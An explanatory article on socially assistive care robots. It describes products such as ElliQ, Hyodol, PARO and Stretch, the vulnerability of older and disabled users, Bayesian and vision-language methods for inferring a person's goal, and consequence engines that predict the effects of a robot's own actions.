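# Socially assistive robots in care: reading intentions, predicting consequences and keeping long-term use safe

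## What socially assistive robots are and whom they help

A socially assistive robot helps a person towards a goal such as health or independence, mainly through social interaction. It may remind someone to take a tablet or demonstrate an exercise, but the person does the task. It can also answer questions, give encouragement or keep someone company. Most users are old, disabled or ill, and many live alone. Therapists also use these robots with children, particularly autistic children. The field took shape in the early 2000s. The machines on sale in 2026 range from a talking table lamp to a wheeled robot with an arm that can hold out a water bottle.

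### The definition and where it frays

*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) describes the field as the intersection of two older categories. An assistive robot gives aid or support to a human user, though until then the term had mostly referred to robots that work through physical contact, such as those that move a patient's limbs. A socially interactive robot has interaction itself as its main task. A socially assistive robot is both, because it is designed to interact closely and effectively with the user in order to produce measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning.

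Feil-Seifer and Matarić's motivating case was stroke. In constraint-induced therapy, a therapist reminds and coaches the patient to use the weakened arm repeatedly, without needing to touch it, and a robot could do the same. Patients who move their own limbs learn skills that carry over to other tasks and tend to exercise for longer. A robot that touches nobody also poses a much smaller safety risk, so researchers can test and deploy it more easily. Feil-Seifer and Matarić acknowledged that a computer touches nobody either, but answered that people readily attribute goals and intentions to even the simplest moving object, which helps hold their attention. They left open whether a physical body leads to better results in therapy.

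Six years later Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2011), in *Socially Assistive Robotics*, listed the parts of one-to-one care that such robots might automate: supervision, coaching, motivation and companionship. Including companionship makes them hard to distinguish from companion robots, but the two differ in purpose, since a companion robot doesn't need a care goal. A robot pet bought for the pleasure of having it around is a companion, but it becomes socially assistive when a nurse uses it to calm a patient with dementia and checks whether the patient is calmer. Classifying such a robot therefore requires knowing what it should change in the user's life and how that change would be checked, which its appearance doesn't show.

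The line between socially and physically assistive robots used to be clearer. Physically assistive robots help by moving objects or touching the person, and the standard examples are feeding and dressing. Ingenia's *The future of assistive robots* explains why touch makes mistakes more serious. A feeding robot brings a fork to someone's face, and even a robot that helps with a jacket could injure the wearer by forcing an arm.

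This distinction is becoming less clear, partly because robots that do physical work also need social skills. When people help each other, they usually talk as well. The review *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) gives the example of a friend who drops off a prescription and stays to talk about television. It suggests that the lack of similar interaction may be one reason older people don't keep using assistive robots. The review also considers the 2005 account of social ability too narrow, because it covers speech, gesture and direct input but leaves out cultural norms and awareness of the social setting.

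Robots whose main job is to prompt people have gained wheels and arms. Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wants to reduce caregivers' workload, and told O'Brien (2026), in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, that a caregiver "does way more than social companionship". Adding wheels and arms weakens the safety argument of 2005, because a robot that rolls down a hallway can trip someone, however its makers classify it.

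### Robots in use in 2026

The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, which looks like a small desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. It has no face and cannot leave its table. According to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), ElliQ lights up and speaks when its user enters the room, suggests stretching exercises, reminds them to take medication and connects calls to chosen relatives. It also remembers details about the user between conversations.

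Some of ElliQ's limits are deliberate. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the company's chief executive, reports that ElliQ can notify a caregiver when a user feels unwell but cannot access financial data, even if the user asks it to. ElliQ presents a caregiver's suggested goal to the user and promotes it only if the user agrees, whereas doctors and nurses whom the user has connected can set medication instructions directly. In its code of ethics, the company also promises a daily limit on how often ElliQ starts an interaction, but gives no number.

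ElliQ costs from $40 a month after a $250 starting fee, though several American public programmes provide it free. In 2026 Washington State's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes, began to cover it with no cap on the number of recipients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*. In the earlier pilot, participants used ElliQ 60 times a day on average, and 95% of them reported less loneliness. Entrepreneur's *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* reports thousands of users and cites "a 95% reduction in loneliness" from New York State, which is a far stronger claim than 95% of people feeling some improvement. The New York figure also covers only people who had used the device for at least 30 days, so it may well exclude those who disliked it and stopped sooner.

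Hyodol, a soft South Korean doll with a child's voice, greets its owner at the door, sings, chats with the help of ChatGPT and gives reminders about meals and medicine. If the user consents, it sends recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain to a welfare worker, who is responsible for any follow-up. The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) gives the maker's count of about 14,500 in use, including privately owned dolls, government rentals and dolls in nursing homes. The company's head, Kim Ji-hee, deliberately gave the doll a character that depends on its owner, with lines such as "I waited for you all day", because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them.

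PARO, a robotic baby seal from Japan, is an older design with a narrower job. SAEM's *PARO Robot-AIST*, a medical conference listing, describes a device that responds to touch, sound and movement and that American regulators place in class 2, their middle tier of risk for medical devices. Staff use it to ease anxiety, pain and agitation, often in people with dementia. In *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, its inventor, Shibata, reports that 4,000 are in use in more than 30 countries. PARO is closer to a treatment than to a household companion. Elsewhere, Shibata reproduces a Texas prescription for a patient with depression to use it for 20 minutes at a time, three times a week, over three months. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Effects of the Socially Assistive Robot PARO in Dementia Care*, class PARO as socially assistive, which fits a definition by purpose,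 although it could pass for a toy.

Stretch 4 shows the blurring best. It has a slim wheeled base, a mast and a telescoping arm, and people in Begum's focus groups thought it looked like a coat hanger. Its maker, Hello Robot, sells it for $29,950 and says it has two laser scanners that map the surroundings in three dimensions, three cameras, and six laser sensors around the base that detect cords, rugs and drop-offs. Some people with severe mobility impairments control it from a phone to fetch water, close the blinds or feed themselves.

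The Stretch robot in one New Hampshire apartment, however, mostly talks. Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia after a brain injury, lives there with his wife Brenda and the robot, which they call Robbie. According to O'Brien, it rolls out several times a day, asks whether Brian wants to exercise, plays a workout video on its screen and prompts him to eat, drink, take his medicine and wash. Brian does all of these things himself. Brenda, who uses a wheelchair, used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him alone. She now goes to the shop.

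That example comes from one household, supported by a university laboratory. Hello Robot reports more than a thousand users in 23 countries since 2020, but it intends the robot for researchers and developers. Relatively few robots with arms have gone into homes for repeated use, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026).

General-purpose home robots, which in principle could do all of this and the housework too, are on sale but cannot yet work alone. The best-known is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. It sells for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says NEO has impressive hands, which can sense touch and control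 their own force, but still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025 for commercial and professional work, and the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) notes that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

When a remote operator controls a care robot, a stranger judges what the resident wants, using a machine inside the resident's home. A full-size humanoid that loses its balance can also fall on someone who cannot get out of the way.

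### What makes users vulnerable

Older people want somewhat different help from what talking robots offer. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a Kyung Hee University survey of 104 people over 65 who live in the community. Their most common wish was for safety checks in the bathroom, at 32.7%. Help getting to the bathroom at night was wanted by 30.8%, and the same share wanted a response to lapses such as gas left on, unlocked doors or wandering. Among 115 nursing home workers, the most common wish, at 39.1%, was for a machine that walks with a resident and prevents falls. Of the older group, 41.3% expected the robots to be hard to use, 31.7% disliked the idea of a robot touching them, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit. The samples are small and come from one country, but nearly all the wishes concern situations where a mistake could injure someone.

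The same mistake also harms some people more than others, and care robots tend to work with those least able to withstand or correct one. For example, a bump that wouldn't hurt a healthy adult can make a frail person with poor balance fall, and a broken hip in old age may end independent living.

Someone with memory loss who cannot recall whether she took her tablets cannot check a robot's reminder, so the robot's record becomes the only one, even if it is wrong. Impaired speech or movement takes away the ordinary ways of stopping a robot, such as saying no or stepping aside. It can also leave a person with no substitute when the robot breaks down. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, describes the Stretch 4 robot in Hello Robot's announcement as the "only means of interacting with my physical environment".

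People who live alone have nobody else at home to notice if the robot starts giving the evening reminder at noon, as someone in a shared household probably would. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and were not found for some time, and the authorities there hand out some care devices partly to detect such cases. Isolation also strengthens the emotional pull of a machine that always responds kindly. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old Hyodol user who has little contact with her daughter, told AFP that she prefers the doll to people because she never gets hurt with it.

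Children are also vulnerable because they have little experience to judge what a robot is or who might hear what they tell it. Feil-Seifer and Matarić describe projects in which autistic children, or children with heart disease, act out stories with a robot to express their fears. These children confide in a machine that adults have chosen.

Age alone doesn't determine what a user needs from a robot. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old ElliQ user, mows the lawn, trims the trees and tells the device to leave him alone when he has had enough of it. A design that treats him as helpless would fail him, just as a careless one would fail Brian Marquis.

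### Why the robot warns and the person acts

Many of these robots follow a principle from social care called reablement. Menon, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, defines it as the drive to "Support people to do rather than doing to / for people". Such a robot encourages a person to take their medicine rather than giving it to them.

If the oven is on and nobody is cooking, the robot can detect the hazard and speak, but the hazard remains until the person turns the oven off. Menon describes the work of removing the risk as split between the robot and the human. Even a perfect detector therefore does not protect a user who ignores it. She may do so because she is sure that she never left the oven on, or because the robot has irritated her all day and lost what Menon calls social credibility, its standing as something that keeps to the social norms of the home. The 2005 paper had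 already allowed for a patient who receives a correct prompt and still does not do the task.

Giving the robot an arm to turn the knob could close the gap, and sometimes that will be right. But the stroke example shows that reablement protects people's abilities by having them do things themselves, and a robot that takes over every task may speed up the decline it should slow. A designer who insists on independence everywhere, however, would have a woman with poor balance cross a dark room for her glasses. Whether the robot should take over depends on the task, how the person is that day, and what happens if they fail.

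### From observation to action

A hypothetical resident is 84, has mild dementia and an unsteady walk, and lives alone with a robot that gives her reminders, talks with her and fetches things. At seven in the evening she gets up from her armchair and starts towards the hallway. Her evening tablets are in the kitchen at the far end.

The robot's software chooses what to do in a repeating loop. It first observes through its cameras that she is standing, which way she is facing, and that her stick is still leaning against the chair. It then infers her intention, meaning what she is committed to doing, which no sensor can measure. She may be going to get the tablets, make tea, or use the bathroom, whose door is also in the hallway. Next, it predicts what each of its possible actions would lead to. If it drives ahead to the kitchen, it will cross her path, and if it speaks now, she may turn round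 to listen. It chooses an action, which may be to wait or ask her a question, and carries it out. Finally, it learns from what she does next. If she comes back with tea three evenings running, tea becomes the likelier guess on the fourth.

Existing robots often shorten this loop. Robbie's prompts about washing start only after Brian has entered the bathroom, so the software uses his entry in place of a prediction about what he intends to do. Such a rule is simple to build and easy to check, but it also triggers the prompts when he has only gone in for a towel.

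The loop can go wrong in five ways. The robot may pursue the wrong goal, fetching tablets for a woman who is on her way to the bathroom and getting in her way in the hallway. It may have the right goal but act at the wrong moment, such as speaking while she is turning with one hand off the furniture. It may give a correct, well-timed reminder in the wrong manner, too loudly or in the tone people use with toddlers, so that she stops listening. It may miss a need, doing nothing when she sits down again without her tablets, and no complaint or record shows that anything happened. Finally, it may raise a false alarm, calling her daughter when the woman has only knelt down to look for a slipper.

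Making a robot more sensitive reduces missed needs but increases false alarms. If a designer sets it to call at the faintest sign of a fall, it will catch more falls but also make more needless calls. A daughter who has already left work twice for false alarms may not answer the third call.

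## How a robot works out what a person wants

An assistive robot chooses its own actions but takes its goal from the person it helps. Newman, Aronson and colleagues define assistance this way in *Helping People Through Space and Time* and support the definition with a review of more than 200 papers. When the 84-year-old resident asks for her glasses, she sets the goal herself. To act before she asks, the robot has to infer the goal, and its designers must already have decided whose goal counts. Her daughter may want her to take her tablets at seven when the resident wants a cup of tea, and the robot cannot learn whose goal to follow by watching the resident.

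### What the robot can see and hear

Gaze is the most specific evidence of what a person wants. People tend to look at a thing before they reach for it, and according to *Intent at a Glance* (2026), a glance at the cap of a bottle implies a different action from a glance at its body. The paper describes a system that takes the user's gaze from smart glasses and transfers it to the robot's view. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text, then infers what the user wants done. The system suits people who cannot use their hands.

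Without such glasses, a robot across the room can rarely tell where someone is looking, because poor light and obstructions keep its cameras from seeing the eyes clearly. Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2026) therefore used head direction in *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction*. Head direction is less precise: it can show that a resident is facing the kitchen counter, but not whether she is looking at the kettle or the bread.

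A robot can tell from head direction whether someone wants to interact. Yun and colleagues' detector needs no wake word, so nobody has to remember the robot's name. Its microphones find the direction of a voice, and the software matches that direction to a person the cameras are tracking. If the speaker's face points at the robot, the interaction begins. It also begins if someone faces the robot in silence for two periods of two to three seconds each. In a test with two participants in a home-like room, speech and face direction together detected 70% of the occasions when someone wanted to interact. Adding the silent method raised this to 95%, and 86% of all detections were correct. The silent method helps people who find it hard to speak, though the robot could also respond to a resident watching a television behind it.

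Posture and movement show what someone is doing now, which narrows down what they may want next. In *PovNet+*, Robinson, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026) combined video of the scene with the positions of 19 points on the body and the locations of household objects. They trained the system on recordings of older adults doing 11 everyday activities, such as folding laundry and taking medicine. Tested on new people from the same set of recordings, it scored 0.865 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections. In a different room with four new people, the score fell to 0.239. The five other systems compared did even worse, and one labelled more than half of the clips as taking medicine, an error that would lead a care robot to record doses nobody took.

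Robinson and colleagues then trained PovNet+ further on samples that included the new room. In live trials with a robot in that room, it recognised 80% of the familiar activities. Eating, drinking and taking medicine were the hardest to tell apart, because in each a seated person lifts a hand to the face. This is a serious weakness for the resident's robot, which has to distinguish taking tablets from drinking tea.

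People can say outright what they want, but they leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. Someone who says "Help me with the laundry" may want the robot to carry, reach or bend. Some robots also try to infer emotion from tone of voice.

A robot can use a person's habits and the time of day to infer what they want before they move, but dementia weakens this evidence. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 family carers, professional carers and other practitioners for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*. Eleven said confusion about time was the most common kind of disorientation. Eight said long-established routines had once kept people oriented, and one warned that "once routine goes, everything else starts to unravel very quickly".

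The same interviews suggest that a robot could also use a person's habits to detect disorientation. Carers often recognised it because someone was doing an ordinary thing at the wrong hour, such as waiting for a meal or getting up in the night. A robot that discounts a 3 a.m. walk to the front door because the resident never goes out at that hour would miss a sign that carers look for. The interviewees were all carers or practitioners, so the study does not show how people with dementia would describe these moments.

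### Turning steps into probabilities

Bayesian goal inference combines habit with observed movement. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and gives each a prior, which is the probability that the person has that goal before she moves. It then multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that goal would act as she has just acted:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

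The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get probabilities, the robot divides each result by the sum of them all.

Priors can come from counting what she did on earlier evenings, but the likelihood needs a theory of how people move. A common one, which *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) also adopts, is that people favour efficient actions without always choosing the best. For walking, this means that the probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost, here its length:

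P(route | goal) = exp(−β × cost of route) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every route to that goal. The number β represents how directly the robot assumes the person pursues her goal.

The robot has seen only the start of her route, so strictly it should add up the probabilities of all the routes that begin this way. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoid such sums by keeping only the largest term, which belongs to the cheapest route. Applied to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, the shortcut leaves exp(−β × cheapest cost given her steps) divided by exp(−β × cheapest cost from her starting point). Dividing one exponential by the other subtracts the costs, and the difference is the extra effort that her steps have added to the journey:

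P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × extra effort)

The shortcut works well when one route is clearly best. It ignores how many equally good routes there are, so it is less accurate in an open room than in a corridor.

Suppose the robot's model has three possible destinations for the resident at seven in the evening: the kettle, the medicine cabinet and the bathroom. Based on her habits, their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. She takes a few steps that add 2.0 metres to her route to the kettle, 0.5 metres to the cabinet and 0.2 metres to the bathroom, measured around the furniture. With β at 1 per metre, the kettle's weight is 0.5 × exp(−2.0), or 0.068. The cabinet's is 0.2 × exp(−0.5), or 0.121, and the bathroom's is 0.3 × exp(−0.2), or 0.246. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.435, gives the fourth column below.

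| Goal | Prior | Extra distance | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.50 | 2.0 m | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Medicine cabinet | 0.20 | 0.5 m | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Bathroom | 0.30 | 0.2 m | 0.57 | 0.36 |

With β = 1, the bathroom is the more likely goal. With β = 0.2, a more suitable value for someone who wanders, the kettle is more likely because her steps now have little weight relative to her habits. The two goals are equally likely at β = 0.28. Her steps are the same in both columns, so a designer's careless choice of β can determine which goal the robot infers. At β = 0, the robot would ignore her steps and return the priors. At β = 5, it would give the bathroom a probability of 0.87 based on a detour of a few steps.

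The lower value also leaves no goal with a probability above one half. How sure the robot must be before it acts is a separate question that depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Such inference can help even when it is sometimes wrong. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had people share a set of tasks with virtual robots. One robot inferred the person's next task from the movement of an on-screen figure, another changed its plan only when the figure arrived, and another kept to its original plan wherever it could. Wrong inferences wasted time and lowered people's ratings, but the team still finished sooner with the predicting robot, and participants preferred it. However, participants chose each task with a click and the software then moved the figure there, so they could not hesitate, turn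 back or forget where they were going, as the resident may.

### When the path fits none of the goals

A lower β does not fully solve the problem of wandering. The extra effort for a goal is the distance she has walked, plus the distance still to go, minus the shortest distance from where she started. The distance walked is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the robot divides by the sum. Masters and Sardiña (2018), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for the Path-Planning Domain*, showed that a robot can therefore rank goals from the starting point and the present position alone. This saves computing, and *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) notes that software can work out the route lengths in advance. But it also means that if the resident walks a three-metre circle in the hallway, back to the same spot, the bathroom's probability stays at 0.57, even if she does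 this ten times.

Ramírez and Geffner's own formula, which compares the optimal route that includes the observed steps with the optimal route that does not, can do worse. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) applied it to a traveller on a grid who heads towards one of three goals and then loops. With β at 0.1, the aimless looping raised the leading goal's probability from 0.42, when the traveller first reached the looping point, to 0.47 after one loop and 0.48 after repeated loops.

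Masters and Sardina's replacement gives less confident predictions as the path becomes less efficient for every goal. If the priors are equal, all the goals end up about equally likely. If they differ, as the resident's do, the probabilities fall back towards her habits. A robot that treats this result as a new inference from her movements will bring out the teacup because of her habits, even though it has not worked out what she wants now.

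A robot can estimate β from each step a person takes instead of using a value fixed in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot keep a probability for each of about ten values of β. After every step, the robot raised the probabilities of the values that made that step likely, and it gave older steps less weight. In one example, a person steps aside to avoid spilt coffee that is missing from the model used by the robot, a small drone. A drone with a fixed high β predicts that the person will keep to the direct path and can come dangerously close. A drone that estimates β predicts a wider range of movements, so it leaves more room. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because they take a low value to mean that the robot's model explains the person poorly, not necessarily that the person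 is irrational.

Learning β takes time, though. Suppose the robot believes that the resident is heading for the bathroom and is undecided between β = 1 and β = 0.2. At each half-metre step she can go straight towards the door or straight away from it, and a step away adds a metre of effort. Someone with β = 1 would step away 27% of the time, and someone with β = 0.2 would 45% of the time. The robot needs to see five steps away in a row to be 90% sure that β is 0.2, and by then she has walked two and a half metres. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) uses the same 90% level in asking how fast a robot can notice unmodelled behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) suggests that a robot could stop and ask when its estimate of β is low.

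The resident often has a good reason for taking a route that looks inefficient. Because she walks unsteadily, she may go the long way round the table, where she can hold on to the chair backs. This route is longer, but it may be the easiest and safest one she has. Masters and Sardina list an unexpected set of costs, along with drunkenness and deception, among the reasons someone can appear irrational. A designer should therefore fit the model's costs to the person before concluding that she wanders. If the model assigns lower costs to routes with handholds, many of her detours no longer look inefficient and β can stay high.

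Mistakes in planning need a different model. If she wants tea but opens the wrong cupboard, closes it and tries another, her path is inefficient although her goal never changed. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person as a planner with limited foresight who works out part of a plan, carries it out and then plans again. The software keeps several guesses about the goal and the unfinished plan, and extends them as it observes new actions. It inferred goals more accurately than standard Bayesian methods, including when the agent failed or backtracked. This model is closer to how someone with mild dementia might make tea, though limited foresight is not the same as memory loss.

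Even this approach works only if the true goal is among the possibilities. The probabilities of the three listed goals always add up to 1, even if she has gone to see who rang the doorbell. One remedy is to add "none of these" as a fourth entry. The designer can give it a prior of 0.1, scale the other priors down so that the total stays at 1, and assign it one metre of extra effort whatever she does. With β = 1, her original steps put the bathroom at 0.52 and "none of these" at 0.09. If she then walks the three-metre circle, the three listed goals lose weight and the fourth does not, so "none of these" rises to 0.65 and the bathroom drops to 0.20. The one-metre figure is itself a guess, which the designer would have to tune on recordings of her ordinary evenings.

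### Methods that need no fixed list of goals

Vision-language models offer another way to avoid relying on a list of goals, because they can describe a goal that no designer wrote down. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two stages. In the first, a model is given a video and a question about the person's intention, and proposes several goals that could explain the behaviour. In the second, another model compares up to five of these goals with the video and selects the most plausible. The split is meant to reduce invented answers, since the second model compares alternatives instead of producing one explanation in a single pass.

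Rahimi and colleagues report that the software was up to 80% accurate, about the same as the 78.49% people scored on the same test. Their detailed results are 79.93% on one portion of the data and 85.15% on another. However, the software only had to choose the correct answer from five options. Some of the questions also contain strong clues to the answer. A GPT model that answered without the video scored 51.55%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

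A robot in the resident's kitchen is not given a list of possible intentions. When IntentVLM had to generate its own candidates, its answers shared only about a fifth of their wording with the reference answers. That figure understates its ability, because "make tea" and "heat water for a drink" share hardly any words. But a smaller version of the same underlying model, with no special training on intentions, scored slightly higher than IntentVLM on all four measures of similarity in the final test. The two-stage method improved on models trained to answer directly. The evidence for it is much stronger when someone else supplies the options.

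Rahimi and colleagues also assume that the person is neither deceptive nor pursuing an unattainable goal. This lets them treat goal and intention as the same thing, since behaviour then reliably reflects both. The assumption fails in ordinary situations among people with dementia. One family carer told Akinrintoyo and Salomons of a relative "thinking it's like five years earlier". Suppose the resident puts on her coat at seven to meet her husband from work, though he died three years ago. She goes straight to the hallway, takes her keys and walks to the front door. Because she moves efficiently, the Bayesian formula would also assign a high probability to her going out. Either method could correctly conclude that she is going out without detecting that her purpose is impossible. A robot that then brought her shoes would be helping her go out in the dark to meet a husband who has died.

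She may also reach the kitchen and forget why she went. She then has no commitment for the robot to recognise, but the second stage of IntentVLM must still select one of the first stage's proposals. The first stage could propose better explanations, such as "has forgotten what she came for" or "believes it is morning". Whether the second stage would choose them is unknown, because the published tests did not include people with dementia. Rahimi and colleagues warn that care settings require particular caution to avoid misreading vulnerable people.

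### Learning which tasks a person hands over

When the resident does speak, her request may still be too vague to act on. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) resolves such requests by learning which kinds of work a person prefers to give to the robot. A vision-language model watches her daily activities and rates each task as low, medium or high on 15 demands, including lifting, bending, reaching overhead and memory. The software also rates the tasks she asks the robot to do. A simple statistical classifier then compares the two groups of tasks from the past seven days. If she folds clothes at the table herself but keeps asking the robot to pick things up, the classifier learns that she tends to hand over tasks that involve bending.

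When the user makes a vague request, a larger model generates up to ten tasks she might mean. It draws on the current scene, her actions in the last five minutes, her activities over the past week and her last five requests. Each task gets a score for how well it fits the situation, and the classifier gives it a second score for how likely she is to want help with a task that demanding. The robot multiplies the two scores and offers the best candidates as questions, such as whether to bring her a cup. She makes the final choice, so a wrong inference takes up some of her time with a question, but she can reject it before the robot acts.

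Aliasghari and Nejat tested PARAssist with recorded videos in three scenarios, each ending with the same request for help with the laundry. When the user had previously handed over tasks that involved reaching high, PARAssist most often suggested taking a garment from the top of the dryer. When the earlier tasks involved bending down, it most often suggested picking up a sock, and when they involved lifting heavy things, it most often suggested fetching the detergent. At least one of its top two suggestions was both useful for starting the washer and matched to the user's pattern in 9 of 10 trials in the reaching scenario and in all 10 trials in each of the other two.

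A further test removed the preference score to measure its effect. Both top suggestions then missed the user's pattern in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting trials. The perfect result for bending is less informative, because a sock on the floor is an obvious thing to offer to pick up. Each set of ten trials also reused the same videos, so the results show that the software gives consistent answers in a few situations but provide little evidence of how it would cope with different people. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves and left studies with users for future work.

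Generating the suggestions took 75.5, 56.2 and 62.3 seconds on average in the three scenarios. A faster setting cut this to between 20 and 24 seconds, but the number of successes fell to 8, 10 and 7. Someone with poor balance who asks for help at the washing machine may have to stand there for a minute, or may give up and bend down herself. The software can also miss quick actions, such as pressing a button, and then offer help with something she has already done.

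In care, the preference model has a more basic limit, because it counts every task a user does alone as one she would rather do alone. If she climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard because she has forgotten that the robot can help, the software records that she prefers to reach unaided. If she leaves all bending to the robot during a week of back pain, it will keep offering to bend for her afterwards until newer observations replace the old ones. Someone therefore has to compare what she leaves to the robot with what she can safely do, particularly where the aim is reablement.

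### People who move or speak in unusual ways

Robinson and colleagues tested whether PovNet+ could notice an activity done atypically. It first observed each participant washing their hands, eating with a fork and putting on a jacket five times in the usual way. The participants then changed their behaviour however they liked. Some used soap without rinsing, looked at a phone with the fork in hand, or got an arm stuck in a sleeve. The robot recognised both the activity and the change in 87% of trials. Comparing people with their own normal behaviour makes sense in care, because a permanent tremor becomes part of the baseline instead of setting off an alarm every day. But the participants were five graduate students acting out mistakes, and a student pretending to struggle with a sleeve probably moves differently from someone with a stiff shoulder who is becoming upset.

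The system also filters movements before it classifies them. It averages the movement of all the joints and discards anything outside the range in its training recordings, so that fidgeting does not count as an activity. It helps that those recordings came from older adults, but someone who moves very slowly after a stroke could still fall below the lower limit, and the robot would then treat an attempt to dress as no activity. A designer can check for this by measuring the person's own movements before relying on the filter. This check matters even more for a feeding robot, which must judge from small movements when to offer the next bite.

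The detector that Yun and colleagues built failed when users spoke softly, as many people with Parkinson's disease do. It also failed when the camera couldn't see the front of the user's face, which may happen if the user's neck is bent forward. A person with both difficulties might be unable to get the robot's attention with either their voice or their face, so they would need another way to call it, such as a button within reach.

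A robot can use gaze to work out what people want when they can't speak clearly or use their hands, as long as they can correct its guesses. In *MindEye-OmniAssist* (2025), software identifies which objects the user is looking at on purpose, and a language model infers the task. The robot then states the inferred intention aloud, and the user can correct it with eye movements before the robot moves. This check protects people with physical impairments whose memory is sound, but a person with dementia may have forgotten what they wanted by the time the robot asks, and may simply agree.

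## How a robot predicts what its own action will do

Suppose the robot has correctly worked out that the resident wants tea. It sets off to fetch her cup and enters the hallway just ahead of her. She has left her stick by the armchair and is steadying herself with one hand on the wall. The robot is in the way of that hand, so she has to let go of the wall to get round it and may fall, even though the robot understood what she wanted. To prevent this, the robot has to predict how its own movement will affect her, which depends on the width of the hallway, its speed and her balance.

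### The consequence engine

A consequence engine is software that predicts what each of a robot's possible actions would do before the robot moves. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can also work without it. The engine first lists the actions open to the robot. It then simulates each one, including what the people nearby would do meanwhile, and scores the danger to everyone involved. After scoring the whole list, it passes the results to the controller, which rules actions out or picks the best one.

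Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
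| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If every available action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right and deliberately bumps into her.

These scores would be wrong for the 84-year-old resident. A bump that rates a 4 for a sturdy adult could break her hip, so a collision should score nearly as high as the hole. The list also omits the obvious alternative of calling out to her, and an engine can only choose actions on its list. A designer would also have to change the rule to treat small differences as ties. Otherwise, if following her down the hallway scores 1 and staying in the living room scores 0, the robot would stay in the living room whenever she is on her feet.

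Errors in the scoring can be hard to spot. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that a small code change in a later version, even a typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

The time available limits how much the engine can simulate. Winfield and colleagues' simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half second, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each round. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

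### Experiments with stand-ins for people

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on miniature wheeled robots, with a second robot standing in for the human. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square that only the robot with the engine could detect. A tracking system in the room supplied both robots' positions, and the simulation ran on a laptop.

When the robot was alone, it steered round the hole every time. When the stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route, cut across the stand-in's path and then carried on to its own goal. It succeeded in every run. The engine modelled the stand-in as moving in a straight line, which was only roughly true, but restarting every half second corrected the error as the two came closer.

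The rescue depended on the stand-in swerving away from obstacles, which the experimenters knew it would do because they had programmed it. They don't have that knowledge about the resident. If a robot cuts across her path, she may swerve, freeze or grab hold of it.

Winfield and colleagues then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one in about 58% and both in 9%. In the rest it saved neither, and in one of those runs it tried to reach both and arrived too late for either. The successes came from noise, which sometimes made one stand-in start slightly earlier, so the engine detected its danger first.

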